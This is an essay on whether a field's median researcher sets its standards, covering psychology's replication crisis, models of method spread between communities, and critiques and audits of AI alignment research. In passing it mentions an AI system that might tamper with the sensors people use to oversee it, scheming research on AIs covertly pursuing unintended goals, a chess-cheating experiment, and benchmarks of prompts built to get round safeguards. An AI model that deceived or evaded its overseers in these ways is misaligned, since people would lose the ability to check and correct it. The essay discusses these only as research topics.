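The incentive explanation partly overlaps with Wentworth's, because somebody has to decide what gets rewarded. *A systematic review of conference papers*, a study of Japanese social psychology, argues that editors and reviewers belong to the same community as the authors and probably share their taste for surprising, significant results. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication* cites a survey of social science reviewers in which 54% preferred studies with new findings. So ordinary researchers may well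 maintain the incentives, as Wentworth would expect. But even very competent people can prefer new findings, which is different from being unable to recognise bad statistics.

### Noisy subjects and eager audiences

Some of Wentworth's commenters thought he was overcomplicating things. One argued that psychologists have to draw conclusions from noisy data because people are hard to study, and asked whether anyone had a better method.

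Noise probably explains why so many effects are small and uncertain, but it can't explain why so few published results are negative. The median correlation in the SCORE replications was 0.10, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The studies in Smaldino and McElreath's reviews would have detected an effect of that size about a quarter of the time. Yet in a sample of 200 papers from the SCORE journals, about 90% of the reported results were significant. Some true effects must be larger than 0.10, but the gap is so wide that researchers or journals must have been filtering the results.

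Another commenter attributed the filtering to people's desire for answers about how to live, which can make a psychologist who offers them rich and famous. Nutrition has the same problem because everyone wants to know what to eat. Planetary scientists also work from limited data, but the commenter considered their field sound because the public has little at stake in the results. DirectedEvolution, the biomedical researcher who criticised Wentworth's post, blamed mediocre researchers less than commercial and political interests, such as alcohol companies that sponsor research on the benefits of wine.

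An explanation based on public demand fits Gelman and Vazire's suggestion about popular books. It works less well for cancer biology, where few individual experiments interest the public, although a promising result can still attract grants and drug companies.

Another reader recalled a conversation from before the crisis in which a researcher admitted that their work, like most of the field's, had a shaky foundation, and said that this was how the game was played. If many median researchers thought this way, they could see the problem and lacked only a reason to act on it.

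### Could ordinary researchers tell?

Wentworth's best support comes from surveys of statistical knowledge. In 2002 Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss gave 113 people in German psychology departments six false statements about what a significant result means. Every student accepted at least one, as did 90% of the academics who didn't teach statistics and 80% of those who did. Misunderstanding was therefore normal among psychologists, though it was also common among those well above the median.

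Smaldino and McElreath, drawing on a study by Vankov and colleagues, note that psychologists' common misunderstandings tend to make positive results more likely, and that misunderstandings that would damage a career are much rarer. If so, the pressure to publish may be one reason these common misunderstandings persist.

Attempts to predict replications suggest the opposite. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price estimates the probability that it will. Gordon and colleagues report that markets and surveys in earlier projects gave useful information about which studies would replicate, although the forecasts were too optimistic. In a 2020 experiment by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, even people without a doctorate in psychology did better than chance. After reading short descriptions of 27 studies, 233 of them predicted 59% of the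 outcomes correctly.

If readers can often recognise a doubtful finding, ignorance can't be the whole reason such findings spread. But the forecasters were not typical researchers. About half of those in the SCORE survey had preregistered a study (published their plan before collecting data), and a third had worked on a replication. A market can also be accurate when most of its traders aren't, because well-informed traders can move the price.

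*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, compares papers by their citations, a measure close to memetic success. The papers came from the three replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. Times Higher Education reports that those that failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. Among papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the difference was 38 to 44 a year, but that is based on only eight failures and 13 successes.

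Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest, in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. Since experts can often predict which papers will fail to replicate, reviewers seem to make this trade-off with some awareness of the risk. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict replicability in either direction. That would still support Wentworth's view that popularity is a poor guide to truth, but it doesn't show whether median researchers are the cause.

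Researchers' responses to failed replications are more revealing, because understanding a failed replication takes much less statistical skill than spotting p-hacking. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the papers received an average of 14% fewer citations than they otherwise would have, and that the decline grew over time. Some of the remaining citations were critical, and some of the researchers citing the papers may not have heard about the failure. Still, if poor statistical judgement were the main reason researchers kept citing bad findings, citations should have fallen by far more than 14% once the failures were published.

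## Can a small community do better, and does AI-safety research?

If ordinary researchers hold a field back, its most capable members could leave and work among themselves. Wentworth suggested that the LessWrong community might outperform whole fields this way. He described its users as probably very intelligent, nearly all familiar with statistics and economics, and used to norms that discourage predictable mistakes.

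Some LessWrong readers distrusted a conclusion that flattered them. One assumed by default that any story in which "our group" is cleverer than everyone else, and outsiders fail to notice, is self-serving nonsense. The same reader pointed out that Wentworth's description fits much of academia, which is harder to enter than a website. The reader added that nobody on LessWrong has to run a randomised trial before airing a pet theory. Others said a person could become a respected poster without knowing any statistics or economics.

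Another commenter cared more about whether a test could prove a community's claims wrong, and offered parapsychology as a surprisingly good example. In 1968 a parapsychologist tested whether people who felt they had left their bodies could read a hidden number. One subject did, but later attempts failed, which more or less settled the matter. The commenter thought LessWrong sometimes came close to being a field that could never have a replication crisis, because its ideas were too vague to refute.

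### Who controls admission

A small community also has a median member. One reader accepted that a group with a better median researcher will choose better ideas, but saw no other advantage in being small. A defender of Wentworth answered that small groups control who joins, whereas admission to a large field depends on incentives that thousands of people influence. The reader suggested that social psychologists also control admission to their field, since they set most of its incentives, and asked why a thousand people deciding together would do better than a hundred thousand. The defender replied that a single laboratory or AI company chooses whom to hire, and that a few leaders can more easily pursue their own goals when they manage fewer people.

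That reply seems right about laboratories and companies, but it changes the claim by replacing the group's judgement with the leaders'. The outcome then depends on whether the leaders are any good. The reply also fits LessWrong badly, since all it takes to join is writing a post.

Selective admission helps in the one-community model because it raises reviewer competence (ω). For a method twice as good as the old one, with own-method bias (α) at 0.5, raising ω from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the threshold share from 40% to 10%. But if the selective community's members also strongly prefer work like their own (α = 0.8), the threshold goes back up to 40%, so clever people who mostly talk to one another could lose their whole advantage.

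### What contact with outsiders does

Smaldino and O'Connor used a second model to study contact between two communities of 100 researchers each. In one community, 95 people use the adequate method and five use the superior one. In the other, 95 use the superior method. Without contact, both communities stay roughly as they are. With contact, a study's reviewer comes from the other community with probability c, and a researcher looking for someone to imitate considers a member of the other community with probability m.

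Smaldino and O'Connor first gave both communities a competence of 0.5, but set bias at 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. They then gave both a bias of 0.5, and set competence at 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. In both cases, moderate contact let the superior method take over the first community. If nobody copies across communities and the superior method adds three times as much knowledge (δ = 2), we estimate that it starts to earn more credit in the less competent community once about one review in six comes from outside. In the more biased community, it takes slightly more than one in three.

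Copying had a stronger effect than outside review because a researcher who copies an outsider switches methods at once. The second community didn't have to be competent or open-minded. The better method could spread from the community that already happened to use it, even when both communities judged quality badly.

Contact between communities can do harm under unusual conditions. Suppose nobody in either community can judge quality (ω = 0), the first community uses the worse method and rewards only that method (α = 1), and the second has no preference (α = 0). The worse method then spreads to the second community, because the second community's reviewers rate both methods equally while the first community's reviewers reward only their own. A slight ability to judge quality, or a slight preference for its own method, protects the second community. A worse method can also spread if it lets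 people publish faster. In the model this happens only when the extra papers add more knowledge in total, so the model can't represent a method that fills journals with false results.

Smaldino and O'Connor favour separate disciplines in regular contact over a single merged community, which would bring back the problem of the first model. They say their models mainly show what is possible. Both communities stay at exactly 100 members, so the model doesn't cover the crowd of newcomers Wentworth feared in the dispute over $100 billion of public funding. Still, under the model, a group with good methods has little reason to fear outsiders. A group that wrongly believes its methods are good would lose a likely source of correction by cutting itself off.

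### Wentworth's verdict on alignment

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth wrote that most researchers in his own field were streetlighting, or working on easy problems instead of the important ones, and that their work had won the competition for attention. He apologised to the researchers he was about to criticise and linked to older posts that argue for this view. He took it as given and tried to explain how the field got that way.

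Wentworth imagines two graduates of a middling computer science programme, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months to try alignment research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she isn't making progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and gets some toy results. Wentworth thinks these results don't help with the hard parts of alignment, but Bob has something to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens to enough newcomers, most of the field ends up working on whatever is easy. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the same selection would happen either way.

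This story doesn't require a weak median researcher. Alice judged her own work correctly, and Bob may be just as able as she is. The story more closely resembles Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which careless labs multiply because they publish more.

Wentworth's second explanation, which he calls "flinching away", does depend on ability. Carol is also studying latent knowledge when she realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible, that partial progress is useful, or that future AI systems will do the hard part. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work helps, because her friends act as if it does.

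Wentworth argues that people don't flinch from the hard problems if they can see how to start on them, and that the field has recruited too few people who can. He says that most newcomers came through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that these clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He puts the necessary level of skill at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and says that skill matters more than credentials. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He thinks the new recruits should then form a mostly separate community, in which progress on the hard problems would attract attention. He saw the beginnings of such a community at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

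One commenter recalled that Richard Ngo, who designed an introductory AI safety curriculum, regretted making it so accessible and would now include problem sets hard enough to put most people off. This suggests Wentworth wasn't alone in his view of recruitment.

### Replies to the verdict

Leo Gao agreed that much alignment work was streetlighting but objected that most work in every field is poor. Gao guessed that at least 90% of NeurIPS papers do nothing to bring about general AI, yet AI advances alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed.

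The example partly supports Wentworth's view, because a small group at one company outperformed a much larger field that was ignoring it. But the group won the argument by building models that anyone could try, and a separate community of alignment theorists may have nothing comparable to show.

Gao and Wentworth came closer to agreeing about interpretability. Wentworth thought that good ideas spread tolerably well there, and that interpretability research might plausibly solve the core problems if it had ten times as long as we seem to have. He dismissed four other areas on Gao's list as basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Interpretability is one of the largest areas of technical safety research, so it is a big exception to a claim about the whole field.

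In LessWrong's annual review, one reader gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of −4. They argued that what Wentworth calls streetlighting is often correct prioritisation, since a problem researchers can make progress on may be a better use of their time than a more important one they can't. They also said Wentworth had some facts wrong, including the technical background of trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. If the trainees are more skilled than he supposes, his account of recruitment is weaker. Another reviewer disliked the armchair psychology and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting solution.

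A third reviewer gave it +4 and praised the accounts of streetlighting, flinching and student recruitment, but objected that people with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity, without working directly on the central problem.

Wentworth admired the ILIAD conference, but its participants did not all agree with him. One of the organisers shared some of his concerns but called blanket dismissals silly, and worried that they would antagonise people and make theoretical research harder to promote. The organiser also passed on a colleague's advice that people who reject the mainstream should show what they can do better, because building something is one of the main ways to find out that you are wrong. Another participant defended Wentworth's underlying worry, arguing that theorists may struggle to find money and recruits as mainstream work comes to dominate, and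 that an additional theorist may be worth more than an additional experimentalist.

### A field of newcomers

The field has grown quickly. A count in September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in total in 2022. If the two figures are comparable, at least 700 of the 1,100 arrived within three years, so the median AI-safety researcher is probably new to the field. The count is based on guesses about staff numbers at organisations known for safety work. It misses many academics who don't call their work AI safety, and it includes some people in broader policy institutes who mostly work on other things.

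But newcomers don't necessarily set the standards. MATS Research, which runs the mentoring programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees reported a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, so organisations hired very selectively and relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. This resembles the personal gatekeeping that Wentworth's defender described. Senior researchers decide who gets in, which may keep standards high but may also favour people who share their tastes.

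Other answers in the interviews fit the story of Alice and Bob. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Some said a three-month fellowship is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Most technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS Research presents all this as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study.

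Funders also seem less hostile to hard problems than Bob's career would suggest. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, listed about $40 million in grants made over roughly a year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. The grants went to people who knew the LessWrong literature well. The grantmaker didn't think this settled whether funding discourages ambition, but the grants suggest that the field doesn't pay only for easy results.

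### Audits of the research

There is better evidence about methods in AI research generally than in safety research. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 papers from leading conferences, all introducing benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers defined the ability or quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

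Audits like this show how common a practice is but don't show who sets it. The median author may not know how to calculate a margin of error, reviewers may not ask for one, or everyone may be following the leading laboratories, which publish scores without one. The field has also advanced very quickly despite its low figure for statistics, so poor statistics needn't stop progress where the improvements are large enough to see.

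In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and classed 170 (81%) as tests of known risks, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Only two tested for dangers nobody had anticipated. In 79%, the main result was a pass or failure rate, which can count a mild insult as heavily as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. This looks a lot like streetlighting, although known risks do need to be tested.

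In a much smaller study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, alignment researchers usually admit weaknesses in their work but rarely get other people to look for them.

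The audit most relevant to small communities is *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). It examines research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compares the scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and criticises the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having unclear theory and exaggerating its interpretations. In one experiment, for example, models told to answer questions wrongly did so, which may show only that they follow instructions. In another, the researchers defined cheating at chess to include unexpected moves, although the model might just have played badly.

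Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, tight-knit group of authors wrote most of these papers, and they warn of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review. They also credit the field with releasing its data and code, and with using more control conditions than before. They don't count how often each fault occurs, so the critique can't show that scheming research is worse than other work. But they describe a small, expert community making some of the mistakes Wentworth expects of large, mediocre ones.

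One careful researcher, helped by funders outside the field, changed the course of the ape research. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, but when he recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published, funders withdrew from the whole area. This outcome supports neither the idea that the median researcher sets a field's standards nor the case for isolation.

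Large fields can also improve. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers every paper at five leading AI conferences, the share of papers that released both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Leading venues introduced reproducibility checklists during that time, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise they caused. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes stricter rules for safety research, arguing that the field's most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. If NeurIPS adopted them, a committee would set the standard, but thousands of ordinary reviewers would have to apply it.
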